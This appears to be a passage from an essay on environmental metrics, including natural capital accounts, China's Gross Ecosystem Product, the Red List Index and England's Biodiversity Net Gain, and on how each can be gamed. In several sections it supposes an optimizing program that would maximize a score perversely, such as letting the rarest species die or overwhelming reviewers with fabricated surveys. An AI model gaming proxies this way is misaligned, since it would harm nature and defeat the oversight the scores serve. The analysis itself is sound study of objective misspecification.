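| Most welfare, if both have good lives and a deer's is worth ten voles' | 60,000 | 0 |
| Most welfare, if voles have bad lives and deer good ones | 0 | 200 |
| Most welfare, if both have bad lives | 0 | 0 |

Maximizing the geometric mean gives each species an equal share of the food, so both survive. An ecocentrist, who values the living community as a whole, would clearly prefer this to the other five plans. A sentientist, who gives weight only to beings that can feel, would object to the 30,000 voles if their lives are bad. The biomass plan satisfies a sentientist, but only by coincidence. Outside the fence, a biomass objective would probably lead to plantations of fast-growing trees, since plants make up most of the weight of living things.

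Under a welfare objective, the choice between 60,000 voles and an empty reserve depends on whether the lives of most small animals are good or bad, which nobody can yet estimate with confidence. A powerful optimizer that judged them to be bad would drain ponds so that frogs couldn't spawn. If it judged them to be good, it might fill warehouses with well-fed voles, safe from owls, and either result would horrify conservationists.

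Better measurements of welfare would not end the conflict, because people concerned with animal welfare see an owl catching a vole as a loss to the vole, while those concerned with ecosystem health see it as part of a working food web. A combined index would have to weight welfare against ecosystem health, and neither side has a reason to accept the other's weights.

### A bad marriage and its counselors

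Callicott described the split between animal liberation and environmental ethics in a 1980 essay, *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair*. He argued that pain in nature is mostly useful information about damage to the body, and that a philosophy that treats it as an evil to be minimized condemns life itself. Pain does help animals survive, but it doesn't help a young fish that is about to die anyway.

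Mark Sagoff argued in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Bad Marriage, Quick Divorce* (1984) that if people must prevent animal suffering wherever they can, they should be as ready to protect a mouse from a cat as a deer from a hunter. He suggested, with heavy irony, that they should turn national parks into humanely managed farms. He meant this to prove that an environmentalist can't be an animal liberationist. Horta accepts much of Sagoff's reasoning but rejects his conclusion. He has criticized reintroducing wolves to keep elk from overgrazing through fear, because the elk suffer for the sake of healthier vegetation.

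In 1988 Callicott tried to reconcile animal ethics with environmental ethics. He borrowed Mary Midgley's idea that people and domestic animals have always lived in mixed communities, and argued that people owe a cow care because she belongs to theirs. In his view, a wild deer belongs to the biotic community, where predation is normal, so nobody has to rescue it from a wolf. Clare Palmer reached a similar position in *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), arguing that duties to help animals depend largely on how people have affected them. Both views explain why most people feel obliged to feed their dog but not a hungry fox. But limiting people's duties to the fox doesn't make its hunger any less bad.

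In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka treat wild animals as sovereign communities, an idea close to Mathews's. They argue that people should respect these communities' territory and may help them in ways that don't undermine their independence. Horta replied that a community in which nearly all the young die looks more like a humanitarian disaster than a functioning state. Whether his comparison is fair depends largely on how many of the young can feel.

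Conservationists have also tried to make their own work less harmful. Supporters of compassionate conservation want to avoid killing individual animals, even to protect a species. Critics answer that sparing introduced cats and rats can doom the native birds they eat, and that the birds suffer too. The movement has probably improved how conservationists choose their methods, but a strict ban on killing would make some extinctions very hard to prevent.

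The two sides come closest to agreeing about animals such as deer, which can breed until they strip a forest and starve. The philosopher Gary Varner argued in the 1990s that even a defender of animal rights could accept hunting them if it leads to fewer deaths overall, and contraception might achieve the same result without shooting. Fewer deer would mean less hunger and more seedlings. Reducing the population doesn't solve the problem for a species that lays 10,000 eggs, because nearly all its young die even when the population is healthy.

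## Natural capital accounts and whether nature can be substituted

An index of wildlife abundance rises as wild populations grow, whether or not people benefit. Natural capital accounts treat ecosystems and natural resources as assets and record the benefits they provide to people. Measuring forests and factories in the same unit lets a finance ministry compare them, but it also lets an optimizer trade one for the other. Economists have argued for fifty years about how far produced assets such as factories can replace natural ones.

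### Five accounts for one wetland

The UN Statistical Commission adopted the main international standard in March 2021. The United Nations' *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting* (2024) sets out five linked accounts, shown here for an invented wetland upstream of a town:

| Account | Entry for the wetland |
|---|---|
| Extent | 50 hectares |
| Condition, compared with a reference state | 0.8 out of 1 |
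| Services in physical units, per year | 1 million cubic meters of water cleaned, 6,000 visits, 200 houses protected from floods |
| Services in money, per year | $60,000 + $30,000 + $10,000 = $100,000 |
| Asset value | $5 million, at a discount rate of 2% |

A service enters the accounts only if someone uses it. Its price is its exchange value, which is what it sells for or would sell for in a market. Exchange value leaves out anything more that buyers would have paid, as well as non-use values, such as the value people place on a whale they will never see. The United Nations therefore warns against treating the total as nature's full value to society.

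The asset value adds up all the services the wetland will supply, with later years counting for less:

V = Σᵢ Σⱼ ESᵢⱼ / (1 + r)^j

ESᵢⱼ is the value of service i in the jth year from now, and r is the discount rate. If the wetland supplies $100,000 a year forever, the formula reduces to $100,000 / r. Suppose a farmer could drain it and grow crops for 20 years before the soil wore out, and that the soil's contribution to the harvest was worth $200,000 a year:

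| Discount rate | Wetland, forever | Share of that value from after year 100 | Farm, for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10.0 million | 37% | $3.6 million |
| 2% | $5.0 million | 14% | $3.3 million |
| 5% | $2.0 million | 0.8% | $2.5 million |
| 7% | $1.4 million | 0.1% | $2.1 million |

A program maximizing asset value would keep the wetland if the discount rate were below about 3.5% and drain it if the rate were higher. The United Nations recommends market rates for services that private users receive and the government's own rate for services that benefit people collectively. One wetland can therefore have two discount rates, perhaps a high one for reeds that a thatcher cuts and a low one for flood protection. Governments also use different rates, so the program could treat identical wetlands in two countries differently, keeping one and draining the other.

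### Inclusive wealth

The economist Partha Dasgupta used a different kind of price in a 2021 review for the UK Treasury. According to the World Economics Association's *Taking the Dasgupta Review seriously*, the review equates economic progress with growth in inclusive wealth, the social value of an economy's entire stock of produced, human and natural capital. Produced capital includes roads and machines, and human capital includes education and health. In symbols,

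W = p₁K + p₂H + p₃N

where K, H and N are the amounts of produced, human and natural capital. Each p is a shadow price, or accounting price, which is the amount by which one more unit of that asset would raise well-being. Dasgupta (2025), in *Accounting Prices and Inclusive Wealth*, judges allocations by the present value of well-being across the generations, so a shadow price includes effects on people not yet born.

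Gross domestic product (GDP) does not account for the depreciation of assets. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Including nature in economic understanding* gives the example of a deteriorating wetland, which depreciates much as a machine does. A measure of inclusive wealth would include this loss.

Shadow prices can be very different from exchange values. If anyone may fish in a bay for free, boats keep arriving until the profit from fishing is close to zero, and the UN's accounts may then value the bay's contribution at almost nothing. Its shadow price could still be high, because each fish left in the water helps supply later catches. *Unnatural capital accounting* criticizes efforts to build national accounts for nature for conflating these two projects.

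With the right shadow prices, any small change that raises W also raises well-being. The prices are accurate only for small changes, because the value of one more wetland depends on how many are left. They are also hard to estimate, because that requires forecasting how the whole economy and the natural world will develop.

### Weak and strong sustainability

Inclusive wealth is a sum, so a gain in machines can cancel a loss of forest. People who accept such exchanges hold the weak view of sustainability, under which only total capital must not fall. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his work on economic growth, gave its best-known defense in papers and lectures from 1974 on. In outline:

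1. People today owe later generations the chance to live at least as well as they do.
2. They don't owe them any particular thing, such as a given seam of copper, because nobody knows what later generations will want.
3. Machines and knowledge can take over much of what natural resources do now.
4. So people may use up resources if they leave enough machines and knowledge in exchange.

In 1977 John Hartwick turned this into a rule that a country should invest everything it earns from an exhaustible resource, after extraction costs, in other capital. An oil producer that clears $10 billion a year would put all of it into things like factories and schools. Under the assumptions of Hartwick's model, consumption then never has to fall.

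Solow made an exception for unique places such as Yosemite, which he thought it reasonable to preserve for their own sake. The exception is sensible, but the measure of total capital doesn't include it, so an optimizer told to maximize that measure would ignore it.

On the strong view, natural capital itself must not fall. The ecological economist Herman Daly argued that natural and produced capital are mostly complements, so each is useful only together with the other. More boats don't help once the fish are gone, and a sawmill needs a forest. He added that if machines were a perfect substitute for nature, nature would also be a perfect substitute for machines, and people would have had little reason to build machines.

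Daly's second argument refutes only perfect substitution, which few economists defend. His examples are better, though each covers only one industry. A fishing boat is useless without fish, but a town that runs out of fish can eat beans instead. Beans need soil and pollinators, so the town still depends on nature, just on different parts of it.

Under one reading of strong sustainability, a country must maintain only the total value of its natural capital, so it may still replace a marsh with a plantation of equal value. Paul Ekins instead focused on critical natural capital, the part of nature that performs important functions nothing else can replace, such as keeping the climate stable. A planner using his approach has to list these functions, and a powerful optimizer could sacrifice any the list omits.

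Eric Neumayer compared the two views in a book and concluded that neither can be proved false, because both depend on technologies that nobody has invented yet. He still thought the risk of irreversible harm justified protecting the natural systems that support life. This seems the most reasonable position for a government, which can't go back and choose differently if Solow turns out to have been too optimistic.

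### The elasticity of substitution

Economists usually express the dispute with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weight on produced capital K and natural capital N, output is

Y = (½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½N^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If nature becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, producers raise their ratio of machines to nature by σ%. Suppose an economy starts with 100 units of each, so that output is also 100. As nature shrinks, it needs this much produced capital to keep output at 100:

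| Natural capital left | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 129 | 133 | 150 |
| 50 | 167 | 200 | Impossible |
| 10 | 284 | 1,000 | Impossible |
| 0 | 400 | Impossible | Impossible |

If σ is above 1, enough machines can replace all of nature, and an optimizer that could build them cheaply might replace it. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(KN), and the economy always needs some nature, but any amount will do if it has enough machines. Solow showed in 1974 that, in this case, a constant population could maintain its consumption forever on a finite stock of a resource, provided that produced capital contributes a larger share of output than the resource does.

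If σ is 0.5, output can never exceed twice the remaining natural capital, however many machines people build. Hartwick's rule fails in such an economy once nature runs low, unless technology improves. The three columns have similar values in the first row, where three-quarters of nature remains. Data from an economy that had lost only a little nature could therefore fit all three values of σ fairly well, even though those values imply opposite policies once more nature is lost.

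### Estimates on both sides of 1

*Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?* (Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym, 2018) reviewed decades of estimates of substitution in production, most of them about energy. One reanalysis found that capital and energy were substitutes in 144 of 148 cases. But economists call two inputs substitutes whenever the elasticity is positive, and the weak view needs a value of at least 1. Estimates for capital and energy in Canada's metal and cement industries ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. A comparison of 67 countries estimated the elasticity at 0.48 between other capital and energy, and at 1.14 between other capital and land.

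Cohen and colleagues consider most of these figures unreliable. The studies often don't establish whether a change in inputs caused a change in output or the reverse, and many use old or highly aggregated data. The results also depend on the level of analysis, since a coal plant can hardly run on anything except coal, but a national grid can switch to wind. They found only two of the studies reasonably reliable, and both were narrow. After looking separately at industrial energy and farmland, they judged substitutability to be low to moderate. They also warn that estimates are even harder to make for parts of nature that have no price, including most of what a wetland does.

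Surveys that ask people what they would pay for ecosystem services give a higher figure. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023) combined 735 estimates from 396 such studies and found that willingness to pay rose by about 0.6% for each 1% rise in income. If preferences have the constant-elasticity form, the elasticity of substitution between market goods and ecosystem services is the inverse of this number, which is about 1.7 overall, 2.5 for water purification and 1.1 for spiritual and religious values.

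Such surveys typically ask about modest changes, such as a somewhat cleaner lake, so the answers are little evidence of how people would value the last clean lake in a country. Taking these figures literally would wrongly imply that enough consumer goods could make up for losing clean water entirely.

Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues (2024) made a later proposal in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems*. They report income elasticities of about 0.4 to 0.8 from valuation studies and up to 2 from expert judgment. The inverses of these figures are elasticities of substitution between 2.5 and 0.5, so the estimates differ widely and fall on both sides of the threshold between the weak and strong views. They suggest that governments use 1 as a default.

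Assumptions about substitution have large effects in economic models. Benmir and Mori (2025) added several kinds of natural capital to a model of the economy and the climate. *Beneath the trees* (2025), a summary of that work, reports that the estimated damage from a ton of carbon emissions is highly sensitive to the elasticity of substitution in production.

### Prices that rise with scarcity

Drupp and colleagues want governments to raise the price of ecosystem services over time. Their rule is

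annual price rise = ξ × (g_C − g_E)

where ξ is the income elasticity, g_C is the growth rate of market goods and g_E is the growth rate of ecosystem services. If incomes grow by 2% a year, ecosystem services stay constant and ξ is 1, the price rises by 2% a year. At a discount rate of 2%, the rise cancels the discounting. A century of services from the invented wetland would then be worth about $10 million today, instead of $4.3 million. With no time limit, the value would be infinite.

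This is an improvement for a government deciding whether to protect a marsh, because constant prices ignore growing scarcity. But it would be dangerous to tell an optimizer to maximize the total value of ecosystem services at current prices, because destroying nature can raise that total. Under the same model, if half the services disappear and market goods stay constant, the price is multiplied by 2^(1/σ). The total value falls by 29% if σ is 2, stays the same if σ is 1 and doubles if σ is 0.5, the case where nature is hardest to replace.

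Economists can avoid this by using the same prices for the stocks in both years, but the optimizer then values the last wetland no more than the first. An objective based on well-being itself would avoid both errors, but it would need a model of how well-being changes as nature goes from plentiful to gone.

Robert Costanza, who devised the formula for ecosystem health, also worked on the most famous attempt to estimate nature's total value, which had a similar problem. Costanza, D'Arge and colleagues (1997) valued 17 services across 16 types of ecosystem at $16 trillion to $54 trillion a year, mostly by multiplying an average value per hectare by the number of hectares. Their central figure was $33 trillion, well above world GDP at the time (Costanza, de Groot and colleagues, 2014).

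The economist Michael Toman called the result "a serious underestimate of infinity". Nobody could survive without the world's ecosystems, so no payment would compensate people for losing them all. A price per hectare applies to the loss of one hectare while the rest remain. Costanza (1998) defended measuring the total value because human welfare depends on ecosystem services. The total probably persuaded some people to take nature seriously, but Toman was right that planners can't use it to answer any question they face. An optimizer using the average price per hectare would sell the last hectare of wetland for the same amount as the first.

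### What each account rewards

The total area of land doesn't change, so an optimizer can't maximize the extent account until someone decides which ecosystems are better. The condition account has the same faults as other comparisons with a reference state. Physical services have no common unit, so adding cubic meters of water to visits requires choosing weights. The money accounts provide a common unit, but some strange plans score well on them.

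One is replacing the wetland with a machine. When a service has no market price, accountants can value it at the cost of the cheapest substitute that does the same job, provided people would pay for that substitute. Suppose that without the wetland the town would need a $60,000-a-year treatment plant to clean its water, and a company offers $80,000 a year to put a warehouse on the site. After paying for the plant, the town would have $20,000 of the rent left. That is less than the $40,000 of recreation and flood protection it would lose, so the wetland stays.

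Then an engineer halves the cost of the plant. The rent now leaves $50,000, and a program maximizing the town's income drains the wetland, although nothing about the wetland has changed. This would be a good decision if water, visits and flood protection were all that mattered, but the calculation leaves out the dragonflies. Repeating the decision along a whole river without updating the prices could also be disastrous for towns downstream, because the last wetland's flood protection would be worth far more than the first's.

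The money accounts also favor ecosystems near many people. The United Nations notes that the benefits of an ecosystem depend on where its beneficiaries live, as when a forest filters water for households downstream. If two identical woods each provide $2 a year of cleaner air to every person nearby, the one beside a city of 500,000 supplies $1 million a year, while the one beside a village of 500 supplies $1,000. Carbon storage would narrow the gap, since it benefits everyone. Still, a program with a limited budget would probably protect the city wood, even if the village wood held dozens of species found nowhere else.

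That is a reasonable way to choose a park, but the same logic rewards pollution. Trees can only provide an air-filtering service if the air is polluted, and the United Nations acknowledges that rules cutting pollution reduce demand for the service. When a factory upwind emits less smoke, the forest's recorded value can fall. A program scored only on that value would score higher if the pollution returned, at least until the smoke began to kill the trees. Inclusive wealth handles this case better because it would also count the damage to people's lungs.

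Converting land can also raise the score. If a landowner turns shrubland into cropland, accountants record the change in value separately from degradation, and the net effect can be positive. A government could therefore report no degradation and rising asset values while farms replaced its wild land.

### Gross Ecosystem Product in China

Some Chinese governments already judge officials by an account of this kind, Gross Ecosystem Product (GEP), which is roughly the money value of all the final services an area's ecosystems supply in a year. According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Gross Ecosystem Product and Green Growth*, China was the first country to use GEP in economic planning. Yicai Global's *China May Look at Gauging Growth by GDP and Gross Ecosystem Product* describes a proposal from the Jiusan Society, a minor Chinese political party, to assess local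 governments by both GDP and GEP.

Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reports that the city of Pu'er added GEP to officials' performance reviews and told them to maintain or raise it. A researcher who worked on the scheme thinks Pu'er may be exceptional, because its natural environment is unusually rich and the city already judged officials on how well they protected it. The government of Hinggan League, in Inner Mongolia, uses GEP to advertise its conservation work but not to make decisions. Local leaders mostly decide how much weight GEP gets.

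*Theoretical Connotation and Measurement Indicator System of Ecological Green Development Level* (2025) calculated that national GEP grew steadily from 47.17 trillion yuan in 2005 through 2020. But this growth began years before anyone scored officials on GEP, so it is weak evidence about the effect of scoring them. A convincing test would compare similar counties with and without GEP in officials' reviews, and would check the land itself as well as the accounts.

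Chinese officials seem to respond to environmental scores. Sun, Luo, Zheng and Wan found in 2014 that including energy use per unit of output in officials' evaluations led to better energy conservation. But energy use is much easier to measure than GEP. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet, reports that differences between ecosystems make it hard to choose indicators for GEP, and that agencies' data may not match. An official under pressure to raise GEP could try to have flood protection valued at a higher price before planting trees. Replacing forest with tea might also raise GEP, since crops count as a service.

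### Applying the five tests

All the money accounts fail the test for the good of individual organisms. A wild fish can add to the food account when someone catches it, and to the recreation account when someone enjoys watching it, but they give no value to its own life. The accounts fail the test for suffering for the same reason. The UN includes livestock in its list of services, and a chicken's misery doesn't lower the price of its meat.

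The condition account captures fairly well whether an ecosystem works as a whole, because it measures how close the ecosystem is to its reference condition. The asset account depends only on whether services continue, so a plantation that stores carbon and holds back floods could score higher in it than the old forest it replaced. An ecosystem's natural history affects these accounts only if it changes what people pay, so Elliot's copied dunes would lose value only if visitors learned they were copies and stayed away.

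These accounts are meant to measure benefits to people, and they come closer to passing this test than the other indices do. But GEP can rise because more people need protection from dirty air, and at a 7% discount rate, anything that happens more than a century from now counts for almost nothing. Exchange values also depend on who has money. Accountants can easily miss option value, the benefit of keeping possibilities open, when they project current uses into the future.

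Inclusive wealth passes the fifth test if its shadow prices are right, because shadow prices by definition measure contributions to human well-being. But whoever sets them has to know how much each ecosystem will matter to future generations and how well anything else could replace it.

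## Extinction-risk indices and how institutions respond to being scored

The Red List Index (RLI) only ranks species by how close they are to dying out, so unlike inclusive wealth, it doesn't require a price for every ecosystem. Donors already use the Red List to decide what to fund, and in England a separate habitat score affects what developers may build. Both provide some evidence of what people do when a measure of nature affects their money or reputation.

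### The index for ten species

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, which by 2025 had grown to 172,620 species, 48,646 of them threatened, according to Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026), in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*. The index turns the categories of a group of species into one number:

RLI = 1 − ΣW / (5 × N)

W is the weight of a species' category: 0 for least concern, 1 for near threatened, 2 for vulnerable, 3 for endangered, 4 for critically endangered and 5 for extinct. N is the number of species, excluding those already extinct at the first assessment and "data deficient" ones, which assessors know too little about to classify. The index is 1 if every species is of least concern and 0 if all are extinct.

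Suppose a group has four species of least concern, two near threatened, two vulnerable, one endangered and one critically endangered. The weights add up to 13, so the index is 1 − 13/50 = 0.74. Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, also describe weights that follow the estimated risk of extinction: 0, 0.0005, 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. The two versions give these scores:

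| Change | Equal steps | Weights by risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.944 |
| Critically endangered species improves to endangered | 0.76 | 0.989 |
| One near-threatened species improves to least concern | 0.76 | 0.944 |
| Critically endangered species dies out, both near-threatened species improve to least concern | 0.76 | 0.894 |
| Assessors relabel the critically endangered species as data deficient | 0.80 | 0.993 |

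If each step between risk categories counts equally, a planner can let the rarest species die out and raise the score by helping two species that were in little danger. Weighting the categories by extinction risk prevents this, but then the score depends almost entirely on movement into or out of the critically endangered category, so the index's compilers mostly use equal steps.

The first Red List Index formula had a worse fault. If the total threat score more than doubled between two assessments, the index became negative, and further losses then pushed it back up toward zero. A program maximizing the index would from that point have been rewarded for driving species toward extinction. Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues (2007) report in *Improvements to the Red List Index* that a preliminary index for amphibians fell by 104.6%, so real data could trigger the fault. They replaced the formula.

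### Newton's argument

Adrian Newton's 2011 argument that Goodhart's law applies to the RLI runs roughly like this:

1. Governments make a better RLI a goal of policy.
2. The index moves only when species change category, so agencies and conservation groups have a reason to bring such changes about.
3. Some changes cost far less than others, so money moves toward species that are cheap to reclassify and away from species that need more help.
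4. Assessments involve judgment, so people with a stake in the result put pressure on the assessors.
5. The index becomes a worse guide to extinction risk than it was before anyone aimed at it.

The third step is mainly causal Goodhart, in which someone changes the proxy without doing much for the goal. Under one of the Red List's criteria, a species with fewer than 250 mature individuals is endangered. If an agency raises a bird population from 240 adults to 260, and the bird meets no other criterion for endangered, it can move to vulnerable. That adds 0.02 to the ten-species index, although the bird is hardly any safer. The fourth step is adversarial Goodhart, because a second party with its own aims tries to influence the measurement.

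### What has happened since

Newton's argument was a prediction that seems not to have been tested directly. *A framework for evaluating the impact of the IUCN Red List* observes that researchers had not evaluated even the list's general effect on conservation. The index has put little pressure on governments so far. Butchart and colleagues count only six countries that included a national RLI in their reports to the Convention on Biological Diversity between 2010 and 2020. The convention's new report templates will be prefilled with national values where they exist, but governments may replace them with their own indicators.

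The limited evidence on the third step doesn't support Newton. Lin, Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN*, found 1,511 species whose status had genuinely changed between 2007 and 2024. Only 15% of the net changes were improvements, and two-thirds of the improved species moved by a single category. But critically endangered species moved to a lower-risk category than endangered more often than they went extinct, which would be surprising if conservationists were neglecting the hardest cases. This comparison may overstate their success, since the IUCN requires exhaustive surveys before it declares a species extinct.

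Funding can also create the opposite incentive to the one Newton described. Several conservation funds give priority to species in the higher-risk categories, so a group that saves its species may lose its grant. How often this happens is unclear. Lin and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 14,600 projects in which less than a quarter of the species were outside the threatened categories, but those species received more than a third of the money. In *The global influence of the IUCN Red List can hinder species conservation*, Dollar, Galligan and colleagues argue that the list still draws money away from local priorities, especially in poorer countries. If so, relying on the list does harm even if nobody games it.

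People have pressed for changes to the assessments in both directions. Some conservationists objected when the giant panda moved from endangered to vulnerable in 2016. When assessors proposed moving the black-faced spoonbill, an Asian wading bird, from endangered to least concern, critics replied that its threatened status had helped to create protected areas and stop military activity at breeding sites. Their worry is understandable, given that the woylie, a small Australian marsupial, came off threatened-species lists in 1996 after a recovery and then declined by about 75% between 2001 and 2006. But Fuller Lab's *A good problem to have* warns that inflating risk categories to keep funding would undermine the list.

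Industry wanted a lower category for the long-tailed macaque, which drug companies use to test at least 20% of new drugs, according to Fortune (2024). IUCN listed the species as endangered in 2022. The National Association for Biomedical Research, an American lobby group, challenged the listing in its *Petition Challenging the Listing Status of Long-tailed Macaque (Macaca fascicularis)* (2024). Mongabay's *The price of a monkey* (2025) reports that IUCN rejected the challenge in October 2025, after a review found that wild populations had fallen by as much as 70% in three decades.

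The listing survived, but it has not led to protection for the monkeys under American law. In July 2026 the US Fish and Wildlife Service declined for the second time to consider protecting them, according to Mongabay's *US declines to protect endangered monkeys used in medical research* (2026). The United States imports more than 30,000 of these macaques a year. One standard way of calculating national RLIs weights each species by the share of its range inside the country, so a decline in the macaques living in Cambodia's forests lowers Cambodia's score and leaves the American one unchanged. Traders have also passed off wild-caught monkeys as captive-bred. This is adversarial Goodhart again, since the captive-bred label is supposed to show that a sale did not harm a wild population.

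### How the Red List protects its assessments

IUCN's safeguards probably explain why the macaque challenge failed. The rules that IUCN (2016) adopted for 2017–2020 require an independent reviewer for every assessment and conflict-of-interest declarations from assessors and reviewers. Anyone may challenge a listing, but only on the grounds that it misapplies the criteria, not for political or economic reasons. If the two sides can't agree within four months, each submits its evidence and a scientific committee makes a binding ruling. The process takes about 13 months, and IUCN's secretariat has no right to intervene.

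Another rule guards against regressional Goodhart, where selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. A species can move to a lower-risk category only after five consecutive years without meeting the criteria for the higher-risk one, so one unusually good count isn't enough to move it.

Formal challenges are rare. The committee reported receiving one petition in 2021 (IUCN, 2022) and ruling on one in 2023 (IUCN, 2024). This could mean that assessors face little pressure, or that people apply it informally before an assessment comes out.

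The decision about which changes are genuine is harder to protect. Lin and colleagues found that real changes in a species' status accounted for only 5% to 33% of category changes each year. Most of the rest came from better information or revised classification. If a vulnerable species in the ten-species group becomes endangered, the index should fall from 0.74 to 0.72. If assessors wrongly attribute the change to better information, they also change the species' earlier category to endangered, and the index stays level at 0.72. Assessors could make this error by honest mistake or because a government withheld old survey data.

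### A habitat score that buys permission to build

England's Biodiversity Net Gain has put a score under much more direct pressure. It became compulsory for larger developments in February 2024 and for small sites that April. The score is a habitat's area multiplied by its distinctiveness and condition, then adjusted for location, delay and the risk of failure. Cropland scores 2 units per hectare, while many ordinary grasslands in good condition score 12 before adjustment.

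Suppose a developer buys six hectares of cropland, worth 12 units. The rule requires a 10% gain, so the developer owes 13.2 units. Before adjustment, 1.1 hectares of good grassland would supply those units, and houses could cover the other 4.9 hectares. The adjustments increase the area of grassland required, but the developer can still exchange a large area of poor habitat for a small area of better habitat that doesn't exist yet.

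In *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain* (2021), Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues examined developments in six council areas that had introduced net gain before the national rule. The area of non-urban habitat fell by 34%, in return for promises of smaller, better habitats years later. About 95% of the biodiversity units were to come from land inside or next to the development, where the researchers doubted that anyone could enforce the promises. Some of this could be good for wildlife, since intensively farmed cropland supports little. But a small meadow surrounded by houses, cats and dogs may support much less than a meadow with the same score in open country. That would be extremal Goodhart, because the score would reward habitat in conditions where it no longer tracks wildlife.

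Ecologists also compared the score with existing records of plants, birds and butterflies at 24 long-term monitoring sites across England. The score tracked plant diversity reasonably well but showed no relationship with any measure of birds or butterflies. Twenty-four sites are too few to rule out a weak relationship, and the comparison didn't cover newly created habitat. The result still suggests that a developer could earn units by planting the right vegetation without bringing back the animals, an example of causal Goodhart.

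Developers can also try to avoid being scored. eftec's *BNG in Small Developments* (2025) describes an exemption for projects that affect less than 25 square meters of habitat and no priority habitat. eftec's research on the first year found signs of poor implementation, including possible misuse of this exemption (eftec, 2025). If developers understated the habitat they affected, this is adversarial Goodhart. A better formula wouldn't help, because exempt projects don't have to use it.

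Developers must first try to make up the loss on their own site and can then buy units elsewhere. Before the scheme began, forecasts put the market for these units at £135 million to £274 million a year, but the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery reports that demand may be lower than expected. Lower demand could make results harder to check, because outsiders can follow purchased units on a public register more easily than gains on a developer's own land. Oxford University's *Early outcomes of England's new biodiversity offset market* used the register's entries up to May 2025 and traced the first year's purchases back to building sites where possible.

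Natural England's *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Evaluation Report (NECR630)* covers 2023 to 2025 and examines how the policy works, what it has achieved and whether it is worth the cost. An evaluation about a year after the rule took effect can show whether councils and developers follow it, but most of the promised meadows and woods have not had time to mature. The rules are already changing. The UK government's *Government response and summary of responses* (2026) follows a consultation on wider exemptions, a simpler score and easier use of off-site units for small projects. Wider exemptions reduce the number of developers who owe any gain, regardless of what happens to the habitat.

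### Offsets and credits

Net gain is a form of biodiversity offsetting, in which someone who damages nature in one place pays for an equivalent gain in another. Biodiversity credits are similar units of gain that a company can buy without having caused any particular damage. In both cases, the buyer needs to know what would have happened to the land without the payment.

*Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* (zu Ermgassen et al., 2023) estimated how offsets affected the area of woody vegetation in the Australian state of Victoria from 2008 to 2018. It covered 2,702 hectares meant to prevent the loss of existing vegetation and 501 hectares meant to let it regrow. The regrowth sites gained an extra 1.9% to 3.6% a year compared with land that had similar soil, climate and terrain. Compared with land that owners enrolled as offsets only later, the extra gain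 was 0.3% to 1.9% a year, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded one unusual parcel. Neither comparison showed any effect from paying owners to prevent losses.

The second comparison is fairer because owners who volunteer for an offset may already plan to look after their trees, and can sell a promise not to clear land they never intended to clear. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this adversarial Goodhart even if every owner is honest, since the scheme attracts owners whose gains its score overstates. The study measured the area of woody vegetation, so it could have missed improvements in quality, such as fewer weeds.

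### What scoring has saved

Conservationists reasonably reply that measured species have often done better because people measured them. Butchart and colleagues report 928 genuine changes of category among land vertebrates between 1980 and 2008. Only 68 were improvements, but conservation work produced 64 of them. Without that work, the status of land vertebrates would have deteriorated at least a fifth faster. Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2020 that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 extinctions of birds and mammals since 1993.

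Those figures show that conservation works, but not how much of it would have happened without the Red List. Akçakaya and colleagues name several large donors that use the list to choose what to fund, including the Global Environment Facility, so the list very probably contributed to some of it. This supports using the list to find species that need help. There is much less support for making the average category of all species a target, because the average doesn't identify those species.

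Leaving nature unscored can also do harm. When assessors revisited birds that they had once called data deficient, 84% of those still recognized as species were near threatened or worse, compared with 12.3% of all living birds. The lack of data did not necessarily put these birds at risk, because many live in badly damaged places that few scientists visit. But a donor who relies on Red List categories has little reason to help a species that nobody has classified, and that includes most fungi and insects.

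### From agencies to stronger optimizers

Evidence about how people respond to being scored is most useful for finding loopholes. If English developers can exchange six hectares of cropland for a small promised meadow, a program with the same objective and powers could too, and it could search every field in the country for the cheapest exchanges. The losses in these schemes are therefore a better guide to what kinds of failure to expect than to how large the failures would be.

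The fact that people don't game a score is weak evidence that it is safe for an optimizer to pursue. No sensible conservationist would let the rarest of ten species die out to improve two common ones, because conservationists care about the species and not only the index. A program whose only goal was to raise the index would lack that restraint. Scientists in a small field also know one another and have reputations to protect, which may keep assessments honest as much as the written rules do.

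The Red List's safeguards have worked, but against only a handful of challengers. The list depends on thousands of experts, most of them unpaid, and on a central unit that Akçakaya and colleagues describe as small and overstretched. The rules bar repeat petitions that contain no new information, but an optimizer that could produce plausible new surveys for thousands of species could overwhelm the reviewers without breaking that rule.

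An optimizer might not repeat some human failures. Agencies neglect dull species and run short of money, and developers forget to maintain the meadows they promised. A program scored on the RLI would not favor popular mammals, since a rat's recovery from endangered to vulnerable counts as much as a panda's. But it would ignore snails, because the global index so far covers only mammals, birds, amphibians, corals and cycads.

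## What conservation-planning algorithms do with different objectives

Researchers can run a planning program on the same landscape with two different objectives and compare the plans. This isolates the effect of the objective, which is hard to do with people. The programs in these experiments are weak optimizers with few permitted actions, and nearly all the results come from simulations.

### Targets at the lowest cost

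Marxan, for years the most widely used planning tool, starts with a map divided into cells, a cost for each cell and a target for each species, such as 10% of its range. It then searches for the cheapest set of cells that meets every target:

minimize Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ, subject to Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ tⱼ for every species j

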